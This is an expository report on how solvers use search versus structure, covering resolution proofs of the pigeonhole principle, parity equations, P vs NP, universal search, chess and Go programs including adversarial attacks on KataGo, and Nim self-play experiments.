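| 2 | Step 1; B1 or B2 | A2 or B2 |
| 3–4 | The same with the holes exchanged | A1 or B1 |
| 5 | Step 4; not A1 or not C1 | B1 or not C1 |
| 6 | Step 5; not B1 or not C1 | not C1 |
| 7–8 | The same with the holes exchanged, starting from step 2 | not C2 |
| 9 | Step 6; C1 or C2 | C2 |
| 10 | Steps 8 and 9 | Contradiction |

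Step 2 means that A and B do not both fit into hole 1. With more holes, the same method shows for every set of holes that it cannot hold one more pigeon than it has holes. Ten holes have 2^10 = 1,024 sets, and the proof takes 33,280 steps, far fewer than 10^11. But each additional hole doubles the number of sets. *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes resolution proofs of roughly this length as the trivial ones, and Haken showed that they are almost the shortest possible.

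A theorem like this has to cover every resolution proof, including those nobody has thought of. *Lecture 20* (Nordström and de Rezende, 2023) presents a later argument by Pavel Pudlák that treats the problem as a trial. The Defendant claims that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes. The Prosecutor repeatedly asks whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole and notes the answer, until his notes contain an open contradiction. He is forgetful, so he works from an instruction book with one page for each set of notes he might be holding. Reading a resolution proof backwards from the contradiction gives such a book, about as long as the proof.

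The Defendant secretly places a quarter of the pigeons at random, answers questions about them according to this placement, and improvises for the others. To convict him, the Prosecutor must at some point hold notes on n/4 pigeons at once that, for each pigeon, either record its hole or rule out at least half of the holes. Any such notes are compatible with only an exponentially small share of the possible random placements. The book has to work against every placement, so it needs exponentially many pages with such notes, and no resolution proof can be short.

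Practical solvers run into this limit. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, ran two leading programs, CaDiCaL and Kissat, on growing numbers of pigeons, and the proofs grew exponentially longer. For up to seven holes, though, CaDiCaL with some automatic trimming gave the shortest proofs known, shorter than any people had designed, so the advantage of structure appears only as the problem grows.

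### What a richer language adds

A clause can mention only particular pigeons and holes. Extended resolution, which Grigori Tseitin introduced in 1966, also lets a solver define a new statement as an abbreviation for a combination of old ones. Stephen Cook used it in 1976 to give a short proof of the pigeonhole principle. Suppose 11 pigeons fit into 10 holes, one to a hole. If we remove the last pigeon and the last hole, any other pigeon left without a hole can move into the one the last pigeon vacated. Now 10 pigeons sit in 9 holes, and repeating this eventually forces two pigeons to share one hole.

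Cook's new statements describe the arrangement after such a move. "Pigeon p is now in hole h" abbreviates "p was in h before, or p was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in h". Ordinary resolution then shows that the new statements meet the original conditions for one pigeon and one hole fewer. Grosof and colleagues counted the clauses in Cook's proof and designed a shorter proof along the same lines:

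| Holes | Ways to assign holes | Resolution, set by set (steps) | Cook's proof (clauses) | Grosof and colleagues (clauses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10^11 | 33,280 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 20 | 2 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^8 | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 100 | 10^202 | 3 × 10^33 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

One clause in the last two columns can stand for a chain of resolution steps, so the growth rates are more informative than the individual figures. Cook's proof grows as the fourth power of the number of holes, and the shorter proof grows as the third power.

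Short proofs are also possible without new abbreviations. Heule, Kiesl and Biere designed a system that instead uses symmetry, much as a mathematician writes "without loss of generality" when all the pigeons are interchangeable. Its proofs also grow with the cube of the number of pigeons. *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle* (Buss, 1987) showed that the usual textbook rules of propositional logic are enough for a short proof, since they allow formulas larger than clauses. *Boolean Satisfiability* (Hirsch, 2026) gives another short proof using cutting planes, the method closest to what a person does. It treats each statement as a number, 1 for true and 0 for false. Each of the 11 pigeons contributes at least 1, so the total is at least 11, but each of the 10 holes contributes at most 1, so the total is at most 10.

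A richer language makes a short proof possible but doesn't supply it. Extended resolution permits any abbreviation, and Cook had to think of the useful one. Some programs find short proofs without such help. Bryant (2023), in *Notes on "Bounds on BDD-Based Bucket Elimination"*, gave the standard clauses to a solver based on decision diagrams, which are networks of yes/no branches where two branches merge whenever what remains to be decided is the same in both. The solver's proofs grew with about the fifth power of the number of holes, although it was given no information about counting.

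### Parity equations

Structure gives an even larger advantage when the conditions are about odd and even numbers. Suppose exactly one of Ann and Ben comes to a party, exactly one of Ben and Carl, and exactly one of Carl and Ann. If 1 stands for coming and 0 for staying away, each condition makes the sum of two people's numbers odd. Adding the three sums counts each person twice, so the total must be even, but three odd numbers add up to an odd number. The conditions therefore contradict each other, and we can show this without trying any guest lists.

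The general method is Gaussian elimination, taught in school for ordinary equations. The solver picks an equation, uses it to remove one unknown from the other equations, and repeats this until it reaches a solution or a contradiction. With n equations and n unknowns, this takes about n³ elementary operations, while there are 2^n ways to fill in the unknowns. A solver that tries values one at a time gets little help from these equations, because an equation with ten unknowns rules nothing out until nine of them have values.

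Alasdair Urquhart turned this weakness into a family of test problems. Each line in a network stands for an unknown, and the lines meeting at each point must have an odd or even sum, as specified for that point. An odd number of points require an odd sum, so the total over all points must be odd. But every line has two ends and is counted twice, so the total must also be even, the same contradiction as with the party guests. According to Bryant and Heule's *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021), a 2002 competition included one such problem with only 288 variables and 768 clauses. Twenty years later, none of 32 solvers could solve it within 5,000 seconds. Bryant and Heule's own solver, which uses decision diagrams, solved it in 0.13 seconds. When they added Gaussian elimination, it handled a version with more than two million variables.

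They don't claim that their solver is better overall, and on general problems it does not do especially well. Elimination also stops working when some of the equations are wrong and the task is to satisfy as many as possible, and nobody knows a fast method that always works for that task. Nor does elimination seem to help much with the pigeonhole principle. In *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle*, Braun (2026) adds parity equations to resolution and concludes that proofs of a version of the principle in which each hole has a binary number must still grow almost exponentially. The paper is a preprint, written with substantial help from language models, and its explicit bound starts only at 2^32 holes. If the proof is right, a solver can handle parity fully and still be unable to count efficiently.

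### Can search always be avoided?

Haken's theorem applies to one language of proof, and a solver may avoid its limit by using another. The P versus NP question is whether some method can always avoid such limits. A problem belongs to NP if a verifier can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, meaning at most some fixed power of the problem's length, such as its square or cube. It belongs to P if a program can solve it in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP because checking one assignment is quick, but with n statements there are 2^n assignments to try. If P equals NP, every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, without trying every possible answer. Most researchers expect that P does not equal NP, but nobody has proved it either way.

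The logician Kurt Gödel raised a version of the question in a March 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann. In *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*, Gödel (1956) asks how many steps the best possible machine would need to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number grew only like n or n², he writes, machines could entirely replace the mathematician's thinking on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. He considers this quite possible, since it would only mean reducing the number of steps from N, the number of candidates, to log N or (log N)², and such reductions occur elsewhere. The letter came to light around 1989 (Urquhart, 2014, *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*).

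Gödel's example was whether any square number leaves the remainder 5 when divided by 101. Trying 1², 2², 3² and so on succeeds at 45² = 2,025. The law of quadratic reciprocity gives the answer sooner. Because 5 and 101 are odd primes and at least one of them leaves the remainder 1 when divided by 4, swapping them does not change the answer. The question becomes whether any square leaves the same remainder as 101 when divided by 5. That remainder is 1, which is itself a square, so the answer is yes. Like the argument about Chomp, this proves that a solution exists without finding one, so finding 45 takes more work.

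In the Soviet Union, the same question arose from the design of electrical circuits. *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) describes a long dispute about whether brute-force search, or *perebor* in Russian, can be eliminated. In 1959 Sergei Yablonski claimed to have proved that it is unavoidable when constructing yes/no functions that need circuits nearly as large as any function does. Almost all functions are of this kind, so tossing a coin for each value will almost certainly produce one. But Yablonski showed that any rule of a certain type that produces such functions must in effect run through every function, and his students took this as proof that search cannot be avoided.

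Trakhtenbrot objected that the theorem leaves out time. He points out that a simple machine can print a sequence covering all the functions at one symbol per step. If covering them all counts as perebor, then perebor is easy, when it was supposed to be hard. Polynomial time replaced such definitions in the early 1970s. Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, showed that certain problems in NP, including satisfiability, are universal, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

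P versus NP only roughly separates search from structure. A program whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the input size is in P but impractical, while an exponential search may be adequate for twenty unknowns. The question also concerns the hardest cases, and a solver can do well on the cases that people actually meet. The theory does add a standard that doesn't depend on how a method feels to its user. By this standard, a method avoids search if its running time grows slowly while the number of candidates grows very fast.

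### Measuring structure by length

Running time measures how much work a method saves, but not how much regularity it has found. Mathematicians measure regularity by the length of descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating ones and zeros have a very low complexity, because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are too few short programs to print most strings of that length. Fewer than 2^(n−10) programs are shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings can be shortened by more than ten bits.

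Changing the programming language changes the complexity of any string by at most a constant, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can decide the result for short ones, since a language could have a one-letter command that prints a complete table for Nim.

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is above a million bits. If that longer program were itself under a million bits, it would be a shorter description of the string than the string's complexity allows, which is a contradiction. If it were over a million bits, searching for a string of high enough complexity would lead to the same contradiction. Finding a short program that prints a string therefore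 gives an upper limit on the string's complexity, but in general we can't rule out that a shorter one exists.

Minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, is a practical relative of this idea. It compares explanations of data by adding the length of the rule to the length of everything else that must be stored. It suits Garrido Merchán's networks, which combine heuristics with stored exceptions. At four bits per move, a complete table of the 4,520 tic-tac-toe positions takes 18,080 bits. The 80 exceptions take 17 bits each, 13 to identify the position and four for the move, or 1,360 bits in total. The heuristics therefore shorten the description if they fit in fewer than 16,720 bits, which is about 2,000 characters. For Wythoff's game, a full table of 64 positions at five bits per move takes 320 bits, while the 57 exceptions alone take 627. By this measure, the heuristics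 captured none of the game's structure, although the game has a short exact rule.

A measure has to count running time as well as program length to separate Bouton's rule from the labelling procedure, which is similarly short. Levin's version of complexity adds the logarithm of the running time to the length of the program. For ten heaps of up to a hundred objects, the procedure has to label about 10^20 positions, which adds at least 66 bits. Bouton's rule takes perhaps a hundred elementary steps, which adds seven. The difference of some 60 bits is less than eight characters of text, so a slightly shorter search program could still have lower complexity. With a hundred heaps, the procedure's running time adds at least 666 bits, and the rule has clearly lower complexity.

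### Problems without structure

Some problems have no structure to exploit. If a safe has a random six-digit combination and gives no sign until the whole combination is right, a burglar will need about 500,000 attempts on average, whatever order he chooses, because each failure rules out only one combination. No method can do better than searching without repetition. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, he needs at most 60 attempts. Exhaustive search is a fault only when the lock clicks, because the click is structure that the burglar could have used.

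The proof for the silent safe works because the burglar can only try combinations. Most real problems come with a full description, such as a list of clauses, which might contain a shortcut that nobody has noticed. The best known attacks on a good cipher are hardly faster than trying all the keys, but nobody has proved that a faster attack can't exist. Failing to find structure for a long time is weak evidence that there is none. Linear programming, the task of finding numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities, was among the most famous perebor problems until 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan published a polynomial method for it.

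### Searching for the method

A solver can also search through methods instead of answers. The paper in which Levin described universal problems contains a second theorem, about a procedure now called universal search. The procedure needs a verifier. It writes every possible program as a string of bits, in a code in which no program is the beginning of another. It runs all the programs at once, giving a program p of length l(p) the fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time. The code ensures that these fractions add up to no more than one. Whenever a program produces an answer, the verifier checks it, and the procedure stops as soon as an answer is correct. Programs that give wrong answers or run forever only use up their share of the time.

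Suppose some program of l bits solves the problem in t steps, including the time for the check. Universal search runs it for one step in every 2^l, so it finishes after at most about 2^l × t steps. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on the size of the problem. If the fastest program takes n² steps on problems of size n, universal search also takes some constant times n². Up to a constant factor, it matches the fastest solver for every problem with checkable answers, although whoever runs it need not know anything about the problem. The guarantee holds only for problems that have a solution, because otherwise the search never ends.

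The constant makes universal search useless in practice. For a program of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, the constant is 2^100, or roughly 10^30. If such a program solved a problem in a millionth of a second, universal search might need 4 × 10^16 years. For a program of a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits, the constant is about 10^2408.

Which kind of program finishes first depends on the size of the problem. For any given case, one program prints the right answer and is about as long as that answer. If the answer has 20 bits, universal search gives this program about a millionth of the time, and it will finish long before a 100-bit program that uses a general rule. If the answer has 1,000 bits, the general rule will finish first, unless it is extremely slow. If the answer has no regularity, no program finishes sooner than the one that prints it, and universal search becomes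 an ordinary search through all answers. Trakhtenbrot concludes that perebor is in this sense optimal after all, provided the search tries candidates in order of Levin's complexity instead of their length.

Universal search starts from scratch on every problem, even one similar to a problem it has already solved. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) describes a variant that also tries programs that reuse what earlier searches have found. Someone who expects many problems of one kind can go further and keep the winning program. The enormous constant then applies only to the first search, and each later problem takes only as long as the program needs to run.

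Universal search is a very crude exhaustive search, but the program it finds may use Bouton's rule, and that program uses the structure of Nim as fully as if Bouton had written it. Oltean's search for formulas did the same on a small scale. Conversely, it takes insight to see that two simple rules are enough to label every position of a game, but the resulting procedure is an exhaustive search. How a solver came about and how it works are therefore separate questions. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible weights, and this leaves open whether the trained network has stored its answers, searches for them or computes them by a rule.

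## Evidence from board-game programs

Board games allow a comparison of stored answers, search and learned rules, because programs of all three kinds have played the same games. Some games also have exact solutions, and Zhou and Riis recall two standards for these. A weak solution secures the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent. A strong solution gives the best move in every position that can arise.

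Connect Four has been solved both with the help of structural rules and by brute force. Players drop discs into seven columns of six squares and try to line up four of their own. In 1988 the Dutch computer scientist Victor Allis proved that the first player can win, using a program that combined search with nine strategic rules. Under one of these, which he called claimeven, the second player answers every disc by placing another on top of it. Each column has an even number of squares, so this reply is always available, and it gives the second player every square in the second, fourth and sixth rows. If the first player can't complete a line without one of those squares, the second player is safe and the program can stop searching. In 1995 John Tromp strongly solved the game by brute force and confirmed the result. His solution covers more positions than Allis's, but Allis's rules show why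 some of them are safe.

### Chess endgame tables

Chess has far too many positions for a strong solution, but endgames with few pieces do not. To solve king and rook against king, a program lists every arrangement of the three pieces with either side to move and marks the checkmates as lost. It then works backwards with the same two rules as in Nim, and also records how many moves each win takes. Unlike Nim, chess allows players to repeat positions forever, so some positions never receive a label, and these are the draws.

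Since 2018, chess endgame tables have covered all of the more than 4 × 10^14 positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. Play from the tables is perfect and globally coherent in these positions. Some wins take more than 500 moves, most of which look aimless even to grandmasters. Each entry gives the result and the distance to the end of the game, but doesn't explain why the result holds.

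Ken Thompson of Bell Labs built a table for the chess endgame of queen against rook, which players considered a routine win for the queen. In the late 1970s, the American grandmaster Walter Browne bet that he could beat the table with the queen within fifty moves. He lost because the table supplied defensive moves that no person would have chosen. He then studied the endgame and won a rematch with no moves to spare.

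Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence in Edinburgh, wanted to derive rules that people could use from tables of solved endgame positions. A full table needs more memory than a person has, and a full search needs more calculation, so a usable method must lie between the two, in what he called the "human window". Ross Quinlan's program ID3 seemed to offer such a method. From solved positions with king and rook against king and knight, it derived decision trees, each a series of questions about the position that ends in a verdict. The trees were accurate and fast, but chess experts couldn't follow them. Alen Shapiro, who worked with Michie, then asked an expert to divide a different endgame into named subproblems, and had the program derive a small tree for each. People could read these trees, though part of the structure came from the expert.

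In 1988 Michie turned this experience into three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if examples improve its later performance. It meets the strong criterion if it can also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion also requires people to perform better after receiving these statements. ID3's trees met the strong criterion but not the ultra-strong one. A table contains no explicit rules, although Browne learned something from one by his own effort.

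### How many positions a player examines

Outside the endgame, chess players and programs have to choose which positions to examine, and the number examined differs enormously among them. The table uses the programs' published speeds and assumes three minutes per move.

| Player | Positions per second | Positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | up to 200 million | 36 billion |
| Stockfish, 2018 match against AlphaZero | 60 million | 11 billion |
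| AlphaZero, 2018 | 60,000 | 11 million |
| Human master | | rarely more than 100 |

AlphaZero won its match against Stockfish, the leading conventional chess engine, while examining a thousandth as many positions. But each evaluation by AlphaZero's neural network takes many millions of arithmetic operations, so its total computation was not reduced by the same factor. AlphaZero used more of its computation to evaluate each position and less to search through many of them.

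The figure for human players goes back to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players to think aloud over unfamiliar positions. Grandmasters chose better moves than club players, but they didn't clearly examine more positions or look further ahead. *Adaptive Expert Decision Making* (Campitelli and Gobet, 2004) later found that strong players do search more and deeper when a position requires it. Even then, they examine very few positions compared with a machine.

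In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) investigated what chess masters use in place of search. They showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master correctly placed about sixteen pieces and a beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Masters therefore recognise familiar groups of pieces, and are commonly estimated to know about 50,000 of them. This stock of patterns resembles Levesque's intermediate books of sums, which combine a large table with a procedure for using it, and differs from both a list of positions and a principle like Bouton's.

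### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), generalized from this history in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into programs, which helped at first, but methods that used more computation later overtook them. Massive search succeeded in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computation grows, and he advises researchers to build in ways of discovering structure instead of the structure they have already discovered.

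Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. Image-recognition networks, for instance, work well because people designed them to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. The machine-learning researcher Max Welling objected that Go is a special case, since anyone who knows its rules can generate unlimited training games. In most fields, he argued, data are scarce and built-in knowledge has to make up for the shortage.

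Later game programs provide some evidence for both sides. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play, as Sutton would recommend. But Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, report that KataGo's improvements over earlier programs, some general and some specific to Go, made its training more efficient by several orders of magnitude. One of these improvements is an input that marks stones the opponent can capture by a well-known chase across the board.

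Sutton's lesson is about who should supply the structure. It does not establish whether a successful program uses any, because a program that follows his advice might end up with a principle, a stock of patterns or neither.

### Chess without search

Removing the search is one way to test how much a learned evaluation contains. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess with no search at run time. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from ten million Lichess games, at 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 8,864 days. The network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, learned to predict which of 128 ranges each estimate fell into. To choose a move, it evaluates each legal move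 once, about thirty in a typical position, and picks the one it rates highest.

The network can't have stored its training data as a plain list. At seven bits per estimate, the list would take about 107 billion bits, while 270 million parameters of 32 bits each hold fewer than nine billion. New games also soon reach positions that the training games never contained. In a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of the starting positions had occurred in training, but the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the whole sequence of moves was right.

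Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast games, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament among programs with and without search:

| Program | Network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| The new network | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | | 2935 |

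Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Both programs played very strongly on learned judgement alone, but searching only 400 simulated lines per move raised their ratings by well over 400 Elo points. A player with a 400-point rating lead scores about ten times as much as the opponent.

The network receives only the current position, so it can't detect when a third repetition is about to make the game a draw. In overwhelmingly won positions, it rates many moves equally and may switch between winning plans without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all had a winning chance above 99%, so the network's playing-strength rating partly reflects help from a search program. A chess master who studied its games also found occasional tactical mistakes, which other programs may exploit more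 often than people do.

The network learned from Stockfish's search, but this doesn't establish how it works, and the same is true of programs found by universal search. The network's layers might also do some look-ahead of their own, which only inspecting the computation could show.

A later network from the Leela project behaves in ways that are hard to explain by surface resemblance. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero Team, 2024) describes a position in which the network advances a pawn to trap a white rook, whose retreat is blocked by a white pawn behind it. Without that white pawn, the network doesn't advance its own. In this small test, the network's choice changes with the detail that makes the trap work. The network also recognises a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break, and finds the only move that keeps the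 draw. These are selected examples, so they show what the network can do but not how often it does it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If a learned evaluation contains reusable structure, people might be able to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in the network's activations that separate the lines of play it prefers from those it rejects. They kept only directions that helped another program choose moves and that contained something absent from human games. They treated each remaining direction as a "concept" and selected the chess positions in which it mattered most.

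Four grandmasters first solved a set of these positions, then saw AlphaZero's calculations for them, and finally solved new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each grandmaster attempted only 12 to 16 positions per round, so the fourth player's gain was a single position. Together, the players went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The study had no control group, so the improvement may have come from practice or an easier second set. Matching AlphaZero is also a stricter standard than playing well. Sometimes a grandmaster mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another.

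Results for individual concepts show more clearly what transferred. In one position, a grandmaster developed a bishop to its natural square at once. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster solved none of the four positions for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. But for a concept about preferring space to material, one player found AlphaZero's move in a position before the lesson and missed its move in a new position afterwards.

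The result from Schut and colleagues comes close to meeting Michie's ultra-strong criterion, since grandmasters improved after learning from AlphaZero. But AlphaZero produced no explicit rule, and the grandmasters had to work out the principle from examples that Schut and colleagues showed them. The result is modest evidence that AlphaZero's evaluation contains patterns that apply to new positions, but it doesn't show that the patterns are correct everywhere.

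### Go programs and cyclic groups

Go programs can badly misjudge some positions. In Go, players place stones on a grid and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat one fixed version of KataGo, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses just before the capture, often only one move earlier.

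The adversary loses even to amateur Go players, so it doesn't beat KataGo by being stronger in general. People can also carry out the attack. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

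More search helped KataGo against the adversary, but less than one might expect. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games. With 4,096 positions examined per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players, it lost 97.3%. It still lost 82% of 50 games with a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. The adversary's trap lies further ahead than the search usually reaches, and because KataGo misjudges the ring of stones, the search rates the position as safe.

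Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already added cyclic positions to its training. The researchers themselves ran nine rounds in which a defender and an attacker trained against each other in turn. Finally, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. They then trained new attackers against each defended program:

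| Defence | New attack | Positions per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions, later version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
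| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks the programs had already encountered. New attacks also took more computation, and in one case more search almost eliminated the danger. But the programs never acquired a general way to judge rings. Most successful attacks varied the size of the ring or the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person.

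KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method breaks down on large rings. The transformer's failure makes that explanation less likely, though Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem. They suspect the cause is training by self-play, or deep learning more generally. A program that plays only itself rarely faces an opponent that tries to build large rings.

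Not every program trained for a competitive game loses to an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. In Stratego, where players hide the identity of their pieces, the program Ataraxos beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* reports that the program's strategy stayed fixed throughout and that Niemeijer knew this. But twenty games against one person are a much weaker test than an adversary trained over many thousands of games. Professionals had also used KataGo for years before Wang and colleagues found the ring attack.

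### Learning Nim by self-play

Go has no known rule for perfect play, so nobody can say exactly how much of its structure KataGo has missed. In Nim, Bouton's rule allows an exact check. Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on boards of five, six and seven heaps, starting with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects and adding heaps of 11 and 13. They then measured how often the network's evaluation correctly separated won from lost positions:

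| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulated lines per move | Correct evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | about 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50%, as good as guessing |

With seven heaps, the network was also hardly better than chance at picking a winning move. Yet its rating against its earlier versions had risen for some 400 rounds of training before levelling off, so it had improved on them without finding the rule.

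Guided search often failed to correct the network's mistakes. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move reduces the 9 to 2. The network gave 97.4% of its preference to reducing the 9 to 1, and more than four million simulated lines did not correct the choice. Fewer than 3,000 different positions can arise from this one, so the simple backward labelling of every position would have solved it at once. The guided search had far more computation than it needed, but the network kept directing it to the wrong lines. In a harder position with six heaps, the network's preference was less extreme, and the search found the winning move after 65,536 lines.

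Zhou and Riis attribute the difficulty to parity, on which Bouton's rule depends. Suppose a Nim position has several heaps of up to seven objects each, and one heap is hidden. Whatever the other heaps contain, exactly one of the eight possible sizes of the hidden heap makes the position a loss. The visible heaps therefore give no information about who is winning. In chess or Go, by contrast, most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who stands better, so a network can improve by learning one partial clue after another. Early self-play adds to the difficulty in Nim because weak players often lose from winning positions, and the network then learns from wrong labels.

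Two control experiments support this account. When the researchers replaced the network with tables for the five-heap game, the program's move accuracy about doubled, to 80%. They also changed the rules so that each player could take objects only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one object at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training. This result shows that the training set-up works, but the new strategy is too simple for the experiment to show whether parity in particular is the obstacle. The network also read the heaps in order, although order is irrelevant in Nim, and Zhou and Riis acknowledge that other designs might do better.

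More information can make the task easier. Riis's web page *NIM* compares a network that sees only the current heaps with one that also sees the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn to restore the even position that the opponent has just disturbed. The player can use the previous position to avoid adding up all the heaps only if that position was even, because the change in a single heap then reveals which columns are now odd. In Chomp, Kong and colleagues found that earlier positions alone didn't remove the program's errors. Training on moves from an exact solution helped much more and produced perfect games on a 10 × 11 board, but not on a 9 × 10 board.

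Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it gets the best result from the normal starting position, perhaps by steering towards familiar positions, and an expert if it finds the best move in any position that can arise. Suppose a game starts with one heap of two objects and a hundred heaps of one. Removing the heap of two wins, because the players then take the remaining heaps in turn, so a champion needs to memorise only that move. An expert must also know what to do with the heap of two after other heaps have gone, which depends on whether the number of single-object heaps left is odd or even. In this report's terms, a high rating measures only a champion's competence, which may be narrow, while an expert's must be globally coherent.

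Search often hides this gap in chess. Zhou and Riis built a chess position that imitates a small game of Nim. Leela's network ranked a losing move first, but its search found the right one after examining three positions. In a position from a real game, Leela missed a forced mate in five even after examining a million positions, although a conventional alpha-beta search would normally find it almost instantly. A broad search takes longer to benefit from good judgement of moves, but errors in that judgement affect it less.

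### Blind spots in human experts

One reply is that human experts have blind spots too. Endgame books long relied on an 1851 analysis which held that a knight could draw against two bishops from a certain defensive position. In 1983 Thompson's tables showed that the bishops win. Grandmasters in the study by Schut and colleagues also passed over AlphaZero's moves when they conflicted with familiar principles, such as not moving the pawns near one's own king.

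Expertise can even cause the blindness. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong players a position with a well-known mating pattern and a shorter, less familiar mate. Many found the familiar mate and missed the shorter one. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares relevant to the mate they had already found.

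A blind spot alone therefore doesn't show that a player lacks structure, or grandmasters would lack it too. How the player learns from the mistake is more informative. A beginner at Go can learn in a few minutes how to defend against cyclic attacks, and the lesson carries over to rings of other sizes. KataGo trained on many such positions and still lost to new variants, which suggests that it had learned particular shapes rather than the idea of a ring. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because no grandmaster has faced an opponent trained for thousands of games against a fixed copy of himself. But KataGo's losses are consistent with the results on Nim, where a program could improve for hundreds of rounds without learning a rule that fits on half a page.

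## Experiments that change the problem

Wang and colleagues exposed KataGo's blind spot by giving it positions unlike those it had met in self-play. A similar test works for any solver whose method is hidden. A tester can keep a problem's structure and change its surface or size, or keep the surface and change the structure, and see which change makes the solver fail. For example, a game in which players take turns moving one of three counters down its ladder by any number of rungs has the same structure as Nim. Bouton's rule still works there, but memorised pictures of heaps don't help. The rule also works for larger heaps, but it fails when Wythoff's extra move is allowed, even though the heaps look the same.

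### A chessboard without two corners

Psychologists have tested people in this way with a domino puzzle. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. People naturally start laying dominoes because the numbers match, but a few dozen failures prove very little when there are 12,988,816 ways to cover even the complete board.

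Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one of each, so after 30 dominoes the two squares left have the same colour, and no domino can cover both. This is the pigeonhole principle again, with 32 squares that each need a partner and only 30 partners. Michael Alekhnovich proved that resolution needs exponentially long proofs for larger boards of this kind, as it does for the pigeons. If the puzzle were about pairing 32 men with 30 women for a dance, hardly anyone would start by trying out couples.

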